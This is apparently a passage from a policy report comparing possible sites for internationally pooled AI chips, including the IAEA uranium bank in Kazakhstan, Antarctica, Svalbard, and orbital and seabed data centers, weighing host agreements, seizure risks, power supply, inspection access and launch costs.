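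The IAEA calls the bank a last resort. A member state can buy from it only if exceptional circumstances have cut off the state's fuel supply and it cannot get fuel any other way. The buyer must also have accepted comprehensive IAEA inspections and have no unresolved problems before the agency's board.

The bank holds 90 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process, in 60 steel cylinders. That is enough for the core of one 1,000-megawatt reactor, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA LEU Bank completes second shipment of low enriched uranium*. The cylinders are in a warehouse at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk, a city in northeastern Kazakhstan.

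### From a proposal in 2006 to a full warehouse in 2019

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American foundation, proposed the bank in September 2006 and offered $50 million on the condition that, by 2008, the IAEA approved the bank and member states added $100 million in money or uranium. The IAEA's board could not agree in time, so the agency's director general asked for three extensions, according to Yudin (2011), in *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*.

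Contributions of roughly $150 million paid for setting up and running the bank. The United States gave almost $50 million, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates $10 million each, and Norway $5 million. Nuclear Engineering International puts the European Union's share at €24.4 million, or about $26 million.

The main obstacle was political, as many countries without enrichment plants suspected the suppliers of forming a cartel and trying to take away their right to nuclear technology. Eight members of the IAEA board voted against a similar Russian reserve in 2009. Supporters of the IAEA bank answered these suspicions by making participation voluntary, so that no country had to give up enrichment to use it. The board approved the bank on 3 December 2010.

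It took another nine years to find a host, negotiate the agreements, build the warehouse and fill it. Russia had filled its own reserve, 120 tonnes at Angarsk in Siberia, about a year after the board approved it. Russia already owned the uranium, the building and the land, so it didn't need to find a host or negotiate transit. Rivals that chose a third country for their chips might face a delay similar to the one in Kazakhstan.

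### The only country to offer

President Nursultan Nazarbayev first offered a site for the fuel bank in April 2009, at a press conference with Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad. Ahmadinejad supported the idea, even though Iran's enrichment program was one of the reasons for the bank (Dalton 2009, *Kazakhstan Offers To Host International Fuel Bank*).

The IAEA invited other offers in 2011. It wanted a country with an industrial plant that already handled uranium hexafluoride and with the right treaties on nuclear safety and security. In *Who Will Host the Fuel Bank?*, the arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis (2011) roughly compared 23 countries with suitable kinds of plants and found that only Chile, Germany and Kazakhstan met all four of his legal tests. Chile's facilities were too small, and Germany was losing interest in nuclear power. Kazakhstan was still the only candidate in 2013.

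Hosting the reserve brought Kazakhstan little money. In Tengrinews' *Kazakhstan has no competitors as possible location for nuclear fuel bank*, Zhantikin, a Kazakh nuclear official, says the country would only lose money. The IAEA pays one euro a year for storage, and Kazakhstan covers the electricity, heating and local staff. Unlike Kyrgyzstan with the air base at Manas, Kazakhstan had no rent to raise, and no rival bidder could tempt it by offering more.

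Kazakhstan gained international standing by hosting the bank. It had inherited about 1,400 nuclear warheads when the Soviet Union broke up and had sent the last of them to Russia by 1995. In return, the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect its borders, as they did Ukraine's. Kazakhstan has since tried to stay on good terms with everyone. It belongs to a Russian-led military alliance, the Collective Security Treaty Organization, sells oil and uranium to China, and has let American companies develop its largest oil fields. Kazinform's *Saudabayev* lists this balanced foreign policy and a stable society among the government's arguments for hosting the bank.

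Kazakhstan is a Russian ally, so it is not neutral in the legal sense. The other countries accepted it as host because its government had a good record on nuclear weapons and because the IAEA would own the fuel.

### Earthquakes and guards at Ust-Kamenogorsk

Kazakhstan offered two sites: the Ulba plant and a former weapons store at Semipalatinsk, where the Soviet Union had tested nuclear bombs. Experts preferred Ulba, mainly because its staff had handled uranium for more than 50 years, according to Tashkinbayev's *Ulbinsk Plant selected as Nuclear Fuel Bank location*.

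Ulba is in an earthquake zone. In February 2013 a regional environment official, Gennady Koreshkov, announced that there would be no fuel bank near the city because of the earthquake risk, according to Tengrinews' *Government decides against hosting an international nuclear fuel bank*. He was evidently not speaking for the national government, because that June the IAEA was still assessing earthquake risk at a possible site and had sent 12 technical missions to Kazakhstan. The agency also reviewed security, environmental effects and emergency plans before its board approved the host agreement in June 2015.

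Residents had some reason to worry. An explosion at Ulba in 1990 had spread toxic beryllium dust over the city, and leaking uranium hexafluoride forms a corrosive gas in moist air. An IAEA official, Terry Wood, went to Astana to reassure journalists about earthquakes and the cylinders. The government also argued that the bank would make little difference. Interfax's *Kazakhstan decides on site for nuclear fuel bank* quotes Vladimir Shkolnik, then head of the state uranium company Kazatomprom, as saying it would add only 5 to 7 percent to the uranium already at Ulba. Construction of an 880-square-meter warehouse began in 2016.

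In 1994, with Kazakhstan's agreement, American teams removed 581 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from the Ulba plant and flew it to Tennessee so that nobody could steal or buy it. The bank there holds low-enriched uranium, which is less tempting to thieves. Kazakh forces guard it, and the IAEA has its own seals and monitoring equipment.

### The host agreement

The full terms appear in the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement between the Government of the Republic* (2016). Kazakh law applies at the site unless the agreement makes an exception. The most important exception bars Kazakhstan from searching, requisitioning or confiscating anything the IAEA owns. Kazakh officials generally need the director general's consent to enter the store.

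These terms avoid the weakness that let Germany get the Czechoslovak gold with an order signed in occupied Prague. An army that occupied Kazakhstan could take the cylinders but would gain no authority to order their release, because the owner's headquarters are in Vienna.

Other terms would be too loose for chips. Kazakhstan may enter the reserve without consent during an actual or threatened emergency, as long as the plant's operator reports it to the IAEA as soon as possible. A host that wanted control of a data center could declare an emergency. Disputes go to three arbitrators, and the two sides could take a year just to appoint them, far longer than whoever seized the chips would need to train an AI system.

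The agreement runs for ten years at a time and renews automatically unless either side gives a year's notice. The first term ends in January 2027. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, was still proposing new uses for the site four months after the notice deadline, so neither side seems to have given notice. A chip agreement that had to last decades would need a longer term, or at least a notice period long enough to move the hardware.

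### Getting the uranium across Russia or China

Kazakhstan has no access to the open sea, so the IAEA arranged for fuel to cross Russia and China. It signed a transit agreement with Russia in June 2015, when Russia was already under Western sanctions for annexing Crimea. That agreement makes the state nuclear company Rosatom responsible for the fuel's passage, according to FAO's *Agreement between the Government of the Russian Federation and the International Atomic*. World Nuclear News' *Chinese transit assured for LEU Bank* (2017) reported that China signed a similar agreement in April 2017. Both agreements cover fuel going to and from the bank.

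The IAEA has used only the route through Russia. The French company Orano supplied the first 32 cylinders, which travelled by sea and rail for more than four weeks and reached Ulba in October 2019. Kazatomprom delivered the other 28 that December, after a Russian plant had enriched the uranium.

The bank has not yet released any fuel. The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* reports, citing the plant, that no country has asked for any. Sending fuel out would be the harder test, because Russia is the world's largest supplier of enriched uranium, and if it cut off a customer for political reasons, the IAEA might have to ask it to carry the replacement fuel. The IAEA could ask China instead, which gives the bank some protection as long as the two neighbors don't act together. Kazatomprom also ships ordinary uranium across the Caspian Sea and through Azerbaijan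 and Georgia, but the IAEA would probably need new agreements to send enriched fuel that way.

A data center would need replacement chips, and Kazakhstan, much like Mongolia, is hard for the United States to reach. American troops or spare parts would have to cross Russia, China or several smaller countries, while China could reach a site near Ust-Kamenogorsk by land in a day or two.

### Russian troops and Russian pipelines

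Kazakhstan proved less stable than its government had claimed. In January 2022, protests over fuel prices turned into riots in which more than 200 people died. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev asked the Collective Security Treaty Organization for help, and about 2,500 troops, most of them Russian, arrived within days. They guarded airports and other important sites and left within two weeks. There is no sign that the troops took any interest in the uranium reserve.

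This was a mild test, because Russia has plenty of enriched uranium. If Kazakhstan had held much of the world's AI chips, the same deployment would have alarmed both Washington and Beijing. The troops came legally, at the host's request, so no rule against invasion would have applied. American officials would have had to decide within hours whether to disable the chips, without knowing how long the Russians would stay or what Tokayev had promised in return.

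Tokayev was still willing to defy Russia. In June 2022, sitting beside Vladimir Putin in St Petersburg, he said that Kazakhstan would not recognize the Russian-backed breakaway republics in eastern Ukraine. Early the next month, a Russian court ordered a 30-day halt to the pipeline that carries about four-fifths of Kazakhstan's oil exports, officially because of missing paperwork on oil spills. Within a week, a higher court replaced the order with a small fine. Whether or not the Kremlin meant this as a warning, it showed how quickly a Russian decision could cut the host country's income.

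The bank has kept running through all this. In September 2025 six IAEA staff and outside experts reviewed it and found the necessary safety and security measures in place, according to the Ulba Metallurgical Plant's *Mission complete* (2025). But Russia has not needed to interfere with the bank, so its survival is weak evidence of how Kazakhstan would respond if Russia demanded something at the site.

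### An offer to store Iran's uranium

A harder case arose in 2026 over Iran's enriched uranium, which several governments badly wanted to control. Before the strikes of June 2025, Iran had about 441 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. Dawn's *Kazakhstan open to taking Iran’s uranium stockpile, IAEA chief tells FT* (2026) reported that Kazakhstan signaled in May 2026 that it would take this stockpile if Iran and the United States reached a deal. IAEA chief Rafael Grossi pointed to the existing bank as evidence that the agency had somewhere safe to put it.

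Rozanskij (2026), in *The Kazakh route for negotiations on Iranian uranium*, argues that the obstacle is trust. If the deal failed, Iran would want its uranium back, and only Russia or China could guarantee that against American objections. Even if a small custodian can promise not to keep the uranium for itself, it can't promise to return it under threat from a great power. An owner of pooled chips would have the same worry about getting them back.

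In November, Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, said that none of the enriched uranium would leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026). Iran had told Russia the same, so doubts about Kazakhstan were not its only reason for refusing. It was still in conflict with the United States, and the uranium was one of the few things it had to bargain with. A government that saw AI chips as its main protection against a rival might refuse to send them to any host country for similar reasons.

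### Why chips would be harder to host

The fuel bank is tiny compared with the market it supports. The world's reactors have a combined capacity of about 400 gigawatts and replace roughly a quarter of their fuel each year, which equals about 100 full cores for 1,000-megawatt reactors. The bank holds one core, so losing it would change hardly anyone's electricity supply. The chip pool would hold most of the world's AI chips, and losing it would affect every country that relied on it. The pool would also be worth far more. The whole bank project cost about half of one percent of what the chips in a one-gigawatt data center would cost.

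The uranium is also useless for weapons without more enrichment, and Kazakhstan has no plant that could do it. A country with such a plant could make at most about 120 bombs from the reserve. The 90 tonnes contain about 61 tonnes of uranium, of which at most 5 percent, or 3 tonnes, is uranium-235, and the IAEA treats 25 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb. But the two countries best able to seize the cylinders, Russia and China, don't need the material, because Russia already has thousands of warheads and China has hundreds. China would, however, be one of the countries that most wanted the pooled chips, and it could start using them at once unless working locks prevented it.

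Uranium is also easier to store. Sealed cylinders can stand in a warehouse for decades with little attention, while a data center needs new hardware every few years and a constant supply of electricity, which Kazakhstan already struggles to provide for its own people.

Above all, the countries that agreed to the bank gave up very little. Donors contributed modest sums of money, and Russia kept its own reserve and earned fees from the project. Pooling chips would require the United States and China each to hand over most of a resource they regard as vital. A small neutral data center that checks AI systems for both rivals, like the one Harack and colleagues propose, would be a closer match for the fuel bank, because neither side would lose much if the host failed.

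## Antarctica and Svalbard as treaty-governed sites

Pooled chips could be placed in Antarctica or on the Arctic islands of Svalbard instead of in an ordinary country. Most governments recognize no state's sovereignty over any part of Antarctica, and Norway governs Svalbard under a treaty that gives American and Chinese companies the same commercial rights as Norwegian ones. Both places already have vaults that hold valuables for foreign owners, but a large data center needs as much electricity as a city, and those vaults need little or none.

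### Antarctica, where there is no host government

Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed *The Antarctic Treaty* (United Nations Treaty Series) in 1959, and China joined in 1983. The treaty reserves everything south of 60 degrees south for peaceful purposes. It bans military bases, maneuvers and weapons tests, though soldiers may help with research. Seven countries claim parts of the continent. The treaty leaves those claims as they were and forbids new ones. Nothing a country builds there can strengthen its claim, so a rival country would gain no legal title by putting a data center on the ice.

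The Antarctic Treaty gives much stronger inspection rights than the IAEA has at Zaporizhzhia. Each of the 29 countries that vote on Antarctic matters, including the United States, China and Russia, can send observers to any station at any time, and all buildings and equipment must be open to them. Observers answer only to the courts of their own countries. It is less clear whether access to equipment includes the data on a computer, so a chip agreement would have to settle that.

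Antarctica has no host government for a great power to bribe or threaten. But whoever ran the data center would physically control the chips. If France and Italy ran it, for example, a rival could pressure their governments instead. The Antarctic Treaty's ban on military measures would probably also rule out a garrison able to fight off soldiers.

A country can leave the Antarctic Treaty only after a disagreement over an amendment, and the process takes at least two years. A similar rule in a chip agreement would give the other rival plenty of warning, as long as the departing country couldn't reach the chips in the meantime.

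The *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty*, signed in Madrid in 1991, bans mining and requires countries to assess the environmental effects of their projects in advance. Until 2048, only a unanimous vote can change the protocol, according to the official notes to Britain's *Antarctic Act 2013*. For the most damaging projects, the annex reproduced on the Japanese government's page *The Antarctic Treaty* requires a country to send a full evaluation to all the others at least 60 days before work starts. The others can criticize the project but have no formal veto.

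### Svalbard, where the host has accepted limits

Svalbard lies about halfway between mainland Norway and the North Pole. *The Svalbard Treaty* (1920) recognizes Norway's "full and absolute sovereignty" over the islands but attaches conditions. The treaty had 43 parties by 2016, including the United States, China and Russia. The Norwegian government maintains in its *Framework under international law* that every state must respect Norway's sovereignty there, whether or not it has joined the treaty.

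Several of the conditions would suit a shared data center:

- Citizens and companies of all the parties may do business on the islands on equal terms.
- Norway may tax them only to pay for running Svalbard, so it could not use a data center to fund its national budget.
- Export restrictions must be the same for every party's territory. Read literally, this means that Norway could not let American chips go home and hold back Chinese ones.

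The chips would also be at risk because the Svalbard Treaty lets Norway expropriate property for "public utility" if it pays proper compensation. Kazakhstan gave up any such power over the IAEA's uranium, and Norway would have to do the same in a chip agreement.

The treaty also forbids naval bases and fortifications on Svalbard and any use of the islands for "warlike purposes". Norwegian coast guard and navy ships still visit, but permanent missile defenses around a data center might count as fortifications. A government that disliked the site could also claim that the data center was training AI for military use, which would be hard to disprove because armies can use almost any capable AI system.

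The ban on warlike use of Svalbard did not prevent fighting there during the Second World War. Germany ran secret weather stations on the islands, and in September 1943 its warships shelled Longyearbyen, the largest settlement, and the Soviet mining town of Barentsburg. The treaty has probably helped keep Svalbard peaceful since then, but so has NATO's protection of Norwegian territory.

### Seeds, film and ice

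The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, in a mountain near Longyearbyen, holds more than 1.4 million seed samples from over 130 genebanks, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine deposits seeds in Norway's Arctic vault for 1st time since 2022* (2026). The Crop Trust's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault* states that depositors keep ownership of their seeds, and only the institution that sent a box can withdraw or open it. Norway controls entry to the vault, which a Norwegian ministry funds and a state property agency monitors. A Nordic genebank receives the seeds, normally three times a year, according to Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *Purpose, operations and organisation*.

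The vault has also returned deposits on request. In 2015 an agricultural research center asked for some of its seeds after losing access to its genebank in Aleppo, Syria. It grew new plants from them and later sent fresh seeds to Svalbard.

The Svalbard seed vault's legal protection is weaker than its record suggests. Under the Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's *Deposit Agreement* (2021), Norway can end a deposit on a year's notice if its policy changes. If Norway's negligence destroys the seeds, it owes only the cost of packing and shipping new samples. Norwegian law governs the agreement, which creates no rights under international law. Genebanks accept these terms because they normally have to keep another copy of the seeds elsewhere, but the owner of a stored chip would have no copy.

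The Arctic World Archive keeps digital records on film in a disused coal mine near the seed vault. The company Piql started it in 2017, and it has since become an independent foundation. By 2025 it had received more than 100 deposits from over 30 countries, according to the BBC's *Visit the Arctic vault holding back-ups of great works*. According to the archive, depositors own their data, but Store Norske, a Norwegian state company, owns the mine and controls access. Store Norske also took over Longyearbyen's energy supply in early 2026. A data center there might therefore depend on one state company for both access and electricity.

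Antarctica's vault is newer and simpler. In January 2026 the Ice Memory Foundation opened a snow cave at Concordia, a French-Italian station on the Antarctic plateau, to store ice from disappearing glaciers. CNRS's *The Ice Memory Foundation opens the first-ever sanctuary of mountain ice cores* describes a cave 35 meters long that stays near −52°C without machinery. France and Italy run the station, so in practice they control access to the cave. The rules on access and oversight are still unsettled, according to the Ice Memory Foundation's *The Ice Memory Sanctuary* (2026). Scientists can settle these rules after delivering the ice, but the United States and China would want them settled before shipping any chips.

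North and South Korea both have seeds in Svalbard, and Ukraine made a new deposit there in October 2026, during its war with Russia, which borders Norway. These deposits are good evidence that hostile countries will use the same custodian. No government is known to have interfered with any of the three collections, but that is weak evidence that pooled chips would be safe from theft, because most of what the vaults hold is a copy of something kept elsewhere, and none of it would give a thief military power.

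### Running a gigawatt data center there

Longyearbyen has about 2,600 people. Its utility sold 35 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, according to Norway's competition authority, Konkurransetilsynet (2025). That is an average of about 4 megawatts, so a one-gigawatt data center would use about 250 times as much. The town would have to double its electricity supply to run 4,000 H100-equivalents, about 0.02 percent of the world's stock.

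The town used local coal until autumn 2023 and has since burned diesel. Edvardsen (2026), in *In Reality, We Are Going to Build A New Town*, reports that Store Norske will build a new diesel plant and add renewable energy gradually. The planning notice *Forhåndsmelding om utredningsprogram* describes three new fuel tanks of 5,550 cubic meters each. A liter of diesel yields about 4 kilowatt-hours of electricity, so a gigawatt of generators would burn

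1,000,000 kW ÷ 4 kWh per liter = 250,000 liters an hour,

or 6,000 cubic meters a day. The three tanks together would last less than three days, and a large tanker would have to arrive about every eight days. At a dollar a liter, the fuel would cost about $2.2 billion a year. The owners of $31 billion worth of chips might be able to afford that, but anyone who stopped two or three tankers could shut them down.

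Distant events can raise the cost of even the town's small power supply. High North News' *Svalbard* reports that the war with Iran raised Longyearbyen's diesel prices. The Norwegian government later proposed 30 million kroner in extra support, according to High North News. Mainland Norway has plenty of hydropower, but no power cable connects it to the islands.

Powering a data center would be much harder in Antarctica than in Svalbard. Antarctica's largest station, the American base at McMurdo, uses roughly 2 megawatts. A tanker usually brings it about 20,000 cubic meters of fuel in the short summer, after an icebreaker has cleared a channel. A gigawatt data center would burn that year's delivery in just over three days. Nuclear power would not obviously break the Antarctic Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive waste but doesn't mention reactors. The United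 States ran a reactor at McMurdo from 1962 to 1972. It produced less than 2 megawatts and leaked, and workers had to ship thousands of tonnes of contaminated soil and rock out of Antarctica.

Cold air makes cooling cheap in both places, but operators would still need somewhere to release the heat. A gigawatt of heat could melt about 3 tonnes of ice a second if all of it went into ice already at the melting point. Longyearbyen could use some of the heat in its buildings. The town's old coal plant delivered about 70 gigawatt-hours of heat a year (Røkenes, 2017, *Longyearbyens energisituasjon i dag og i fremtiden*), but a gigawatt data center would give off 125 times that much. The rest could go into the fjord or the air, away from the frozen ground that supports the town.

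A power failure in winter could damage a data center, because water left in its cooling pipes could freeze and burst them. A Norwegian government study by THEMA and Multiconsult notes that buildings cool quickly in a winter outage and that frost can then damage equipment, so the town keeps almost complete backup capacity.

### Data links and the damaged cable

Two submarine cables connect Svalbard with mainland Norway. In January 2022 something damaged one of them between 130 and 230 kilometers from Longyearbyen, and the other kept the islands connected. Norwegian police thought human activity had probably caused the damage. Journalists found that a Russian trawler had repeatedly crossed the cable, but the police could not show who was responsible and dropped the case.

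Norway is now adding cable capacity to Svalbard. *To Upgrade Existing Subsea Fibre Cables to Svalbard* (Edvardsen, 2026) reports a contract to extend the life of the old cables and equip a new one, Arctic Way. Antarctica has no submarine cable, so its stations depend on satellites.

Poor data links would be less of a problem for training AI than for serving users, but they wouldn't keep a finished model from being copied off the site. A one-terabyte model would take about 22 hours to send over a satellite link carrying 100 megabits a second, and a thief could also carry it out on a disk.

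The rivals might also depend on the link if the chips needed regular codes from abroad to keep running, as under Plan A's kill switch. Damage to both Svalbard cables could then turn the whole site off. If the chips could run for a few weeks without codes, an attacker could cut the cables and use that time for training. A backup satellite link would reduce both problems.

### Remoteness delays everybody

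In good weather, inspectors could easily reach Longyearbyen within the MIRI draft's 12-hour limit, since its airport has regular flights from the mainland. Concordia fails that test because nobody can normally reach or leave the station for about nine months of the year. During those months, inspectors would usually be unable to use their legal right to inspect it "at any time". A crew that took over the computers in March could train AI models for months before any outsider arrived.

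That might not matter if the rivals could disable the chips remotely, because an isolated captor would also struggle to get replacement parts and engineers. If the remote locks failed, though, the rivals would have to bomb a scientific station during the polar night, relying on instruments they couldn't check in person to know what was happening there.

Svalbard is easier than Antarctica for both friends and enemies to reach. The Norwegian mainland is about 950 kilometers from Longyearbyen, but Barentsburg, which Russia still runs, is only about 40 kilometers away. No road connects the two settlements, but a helicopter could make the trip in minutes. Norway keeps police and rescue services on the islands but no garrison. Russian troops might hold a data center for some time before Norwegian forces could arrive in strength, and Russia could then offer the chips to China.

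Such an attack would bring Russia into conflict with NATO, so it is unlikely in peacetime. Norway's NATO membership also makes Svalbard less useful as neutral ground, since China would be trusting its chips to an American ally. The 1920 treaty would give Chinese companies equal rights there, but Norway's government and courts would decide how to apply them.

### Russia and the growing military interest

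Besides being a possible base for a raid, Barentsburg gives Russia a reason to complain about how Norway runs Svalbard. In 2022 Norwegian sanctions held up the town's Russian supplies at the mainland border. Russia accused Norway of breaking the treaty, and after several weeks the two sides found a way to deliver the goods. The treaty didn't prevent the stoppage, but it gave both governments a reason to compromise.

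Norway also decides who may transmit radio signals from Svalbard. Ophaug (2026), in *Russian Radio Station in Svalbard Halt Broadcasts Over Missing Norwegian Licence*, reports that a station in Barentsburg stopped its FM broadcasts after Norwegian officials found it had no license. Its application is on hold. Norway was enforcing an ordinary rule, but a foreign data center would need similar permits for its satellite dishes. A host could use these permits to interrupt the data center's operations without going near the chips.

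Norway and other countries also disagree about how far out to sea the treaty applies. Norway holds that the equal rights end with its territorial waters, 12 nautical miles from shore. Russia and the European Union think the rights extend further, which matters mainly for fishing and seabed resources. The dispute would hardly affect a building in Longyearbyen, though it might complicate efforts to stop a suspicious ship above an undersea cable.

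Security has become a larger part of governing Svalbard. *Building Preparedness Has Been the Top Priority During My Term* (Edvardsen, 2026) reports that Lars Fause, who is about to step down as governor after almost six years, had not expected it to be at the center of his work. *A New Svalbard* (Jonassen, 2026) connects the rebuilding of Longyearbyen with the military build-up across the Norwegian Arctic, where France plans to have a permanent representative at Norway's joint military headquarters from next year. Russia has accused Norway of militarizing Svalbard. A data center holding the world's pooled AI chips would give both sides another reason to watch the islands closely.

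### Storing chips that are switched off

A store of idle chips would avoid most of these difficulties. It wouldn't need a gigawatt of power or give off heat. Inspectors would have to count the chips and check their seals, but not work out what the chips were calculating. If the building had only enough electricity for lights and cameras, nobody could secretly train a large AI system there.

A million H100 chips in their servers, packed without gaps, would take up about 19,000 cubic meters, or 22 times the volume of the Concordia cave. A dry mine in Svalbard would suit them better than the Antarctic plateau. The cave is too cold, because manufacturers typically rate such hardware for storage down to about −40°C, and every load would have to come by plane or tractor. The Ice Memory Foundation needed more than 50 days at sea and a special flight to deliver 1.7 tonnes of ice there.

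Svalbard would also make theft slow and visible. One cargo ship could carry all the chips, but thieves would have to load it and spend at least two days sailing to the nearest Russian port. The other rival could stop or sink the ship with much less risk to civilians than in bombing trucks on a public road. The seed vault's contract obliges Norway to return deposits within a year. A chip agreement would need one change to those terms, a minimum wait for withdrawals, so that neither rival could pull out its chips suddenly.

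The owners would pay for this safety through the loss of value. Suppose that better chips keep arriving and an old one loses half its value every two years. After t years, chips that cost $31 billion would be worth

$31 billion × (1/2)^(t/2),

which is about $8 billion after four years and $1 billion after ten. Few companies would accept that for new chips, though they might for hardware they were about to replace.

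A chip's danger does not fall in proportion to its price, because it still performs as many operations a second as before. If better software each year halved the computing needed for a given AI system, a million stored chips could do after five years what would have taken 32 million at the start.

How much that matters depends on how the agreement treats new chip production. Under Plan A's rapid build-up, a store holding every chip that existed in 2030 would have only about 1 percent of the world's computing power in 2033 and 0.01 percent in 2040, so hardly anyone would invade Svalbard to seize it. If governments instead halted chip production, the store would keep its share and might be the best target in the world.

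Remote storage is therefore more plausible than remote computing, but mostly for chips that an agreement is meant to keep out of use. Under the MIRI draft, existing AI stays in use, so a Svalbard store could hold only the surplus chips. A sealed mine in Switzerland could serve much the same purpose and would be easier for inspectors to reach, but also easier for thieves.

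## Data centers in orbit and on the seabed

Companies have put a handful of AI chips into orbit and some hundreds of servers on the seabed, and several plan far more. A government has authority over every satellite and almost every stretch of shallow sea, although both places look even safer for pooled chips than Svalbard because soldiers could not drive there. Someone on land also has to send the machines instructions, and might control the chips without touching them.

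### Hardware and plans in orbit

The American startup Starcloud launched a 60-kilogram test satellite carrying one Nvidia H100 in November 2025. It has since raised $250 million and, according to EvoDefence's *Orbital compute briefing*, applied to launch 88,000 satellites. Starcloud may have trouble booking rockets once SpaceX's Falcon 9 retires in 2028, as Dina (2026) points out in *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres*.

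Google launched a prototype for its Project Suncatcher on 1 October 2026. *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the prototype carries four TPUs, Google's own AI chips, to test how well they withstand vibration, radiation and extreme temperatures.

China launched the first 12 satellites of its Three-Body Computing Constellation in May 2025, and they have run Alibaba's AI model Qwen3 in orbit. Together they have about as much computing power as two or three H100s. The developers plan 2,800 satellites. *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from NSDPI, a research institute at the University of Virginia, describes the project as part of a wider Chinese military and intelligence strategy.

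These three projects together have probably put fewer than 16 H100-equivalents into orbit, too few for the MIRI draft to require monitoring even if they were all in one room.

SpaceX has by far the largest plan but has not yet put any of its hardware in orbit. On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites' use of radio frequencies, approved Starmind, SpaceX's plan for up to one million data-center satellites. SpaceX has to launch one by 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035 and all of them by 2040, according to *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026). The first should fly in late 2027. Nvidia has designed a computer with 72 AI chips for these satellites, according to *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth orbit* (Udinmwen, 2026).

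### Servers under the sea

Microsoft ran the best-documented undersea test, Project Natick. In June 2018 its engineers lowered a sealed steel cylinder, about 12 meters long, to the seabed 35 meters down off Orkney, Scotland. The cylinder held 12 racks of servers in dry nitrogen, used seawater for cooling, and could draw 240 kilowatts through a cable from shore.

When the engineers raised the cylinder two years later, six of its 855 servers had failed, compared with eight of 135 in a similar group on land. The cylinder's failure rate was 0.7 percent, about an eighth of the 5.9 percent on land. Microsoft suspects that nitrogen helped because it corrodes parts less than oxygen does, and that having nobody there to bump into the equipment helped too. With only 14 failures in all, the true ratio could be quite different. None of the servers used chips like the H100, and Microsoft has not built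 another such cylinder.

China has gone further commercially. The company Highlander placed its first module off the island of Hainan in 2023 and added one with more than 400 servers in February 2025. Near Shanghai, builders finished the first stage of an undersea data center in October 2025, about 10 kilometers from shore. It has 2.3 megawatts of capacity and gets most of its electricity from offshore wind. The planned full size is 24 megawatts, about a fortieth of a one-gigawatt site.

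Cooling wouldn't stop anyone from building a larger seabed data center. A flow of about 50 tonnes of seawater per second, warming by 5°C, would carry away a gigawatt of heat. A large coastal power station uses a comparable flow.

### The physics of a gigawatt in orbit

In a vacuum, a data center can lose heat only by radiating it. A flat panel that radiates from both sides sheds

2 × ε × σ × T⁴

watts per square meter, where ε is the panel's emissivity (how well it radiates, from 0 to 1), σ is a physical constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 kelvins, or 27°C, and an emissivity of 0.9, this comes to

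2 × 0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 300⁴ ≈ 830 watts per square meter.

A one-gigawatt data center in orbit needs about 1.2 square kilometers of radiator. Sunlight there delivers 1,361 watts per square meter, so solar panels that convert 30 percent of it would have to cover about 2.5 square kilometers to power the data center.

Both figures are too low for a real design. The radiators also absorb heat from the sun and the Earth. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) puts this heat at about 137 watts per square meter, which raises the radiator area needed to about 1.45 square kilometers. For the solar panels, Forethought assumes cheap silicon cells that convert 20 percent of the sunlight and lose 8 percent of their output each year. Supplying a gigawatt for five years would need about 8 square kilometers of panels at the power density of SpaceX's Starlink V3 satellites.

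Weight matters more than area because the radiators have to be launched. Forethought's radiator designs would weigh between 2,800 and 5,700 tonnes for a gigawatt, compared with about 77,000 tonnes for radiators like those on the International Space Station, but nobody has flown anything like Forethought's designs at that scale. Forethought estimates that 145 launches of SpaceX's Starship rocket could carry perhaps half a gigawatt of complete satellites, so a gigawatt would take about 290.

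### Why training is harder than answering questions

Chips that train a large model together exchange data constantly. Commercial laser links between satellites carry 1 to 100 gigabits a second, but Google's engineers want about 10,000. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) proposes flying 81 satellites within a kilometer of a central one, with neighbors only 100 to 200 meters apart. The team has sent 800 gigabits a second each way across a laboratory bench.

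Radiation is a smaller obstacle. The engineers fired protons at a TPU, and its memory began to malfunction only at nearly three times the dose they expect over five years. The chip also made undetected errors, at a rate equivalent to about nine a year in orbit. That rate hardly matters for one chip used to answer questions, but a training run on a million chips would have one such error every three or four seconds. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say the effect on training needs more study.

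Orbital data centers may therefore be better suited to the work an agreement would allow than to the work it would forbid. Satellites working separately could answer users' questions but would be poor at training a dangerous new model, so a thief would gain less from them. This protection would weaken if Google's tight clusters of satellites worked, or if developers found ways to train with less communication.

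### What launches would have to cost

Forethought estimates that launches now cost about $1,500 per kilogram. At that price, launching a gigawatt data center would cost about $65 billion, roughly twice the value of its chips. Forethought's estimates for running a gigawatt data center for five years, including $25.6 billion for computing hardware, show how far launch prices have to fall.

| Where the gigawatt is | Launch cost per kilogram | Total for five years |
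|---|---|---|
| On land, with grid power | None | $37.6 billion |
| On land, with solar and gas | None | $36.8 billion |
| In orbit | $250 | $48.2 billion |
| In orbit | $100 | $35.0 billion |
| In orbit | $50 | $30.3 billion |

The two cheaper orbital estimates also assume lighter equipment. To reach $100, SpaceX would have to fly each Starship about ten times. By early 2026 it had made 11 test flights and had never reused the upper stage.

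Google's engineers are more cautious about timing. They calculate that launch prices could fall below $200 per kilogram by about 2035 if SpaceX keeps cutting them by 20 percent each time it doubles the total mass it has launched. Reaching that price would take about 180 Starship launches a year for a decade. With 72 percent less mass launched, the price would still fall to about $300 per kilogram.

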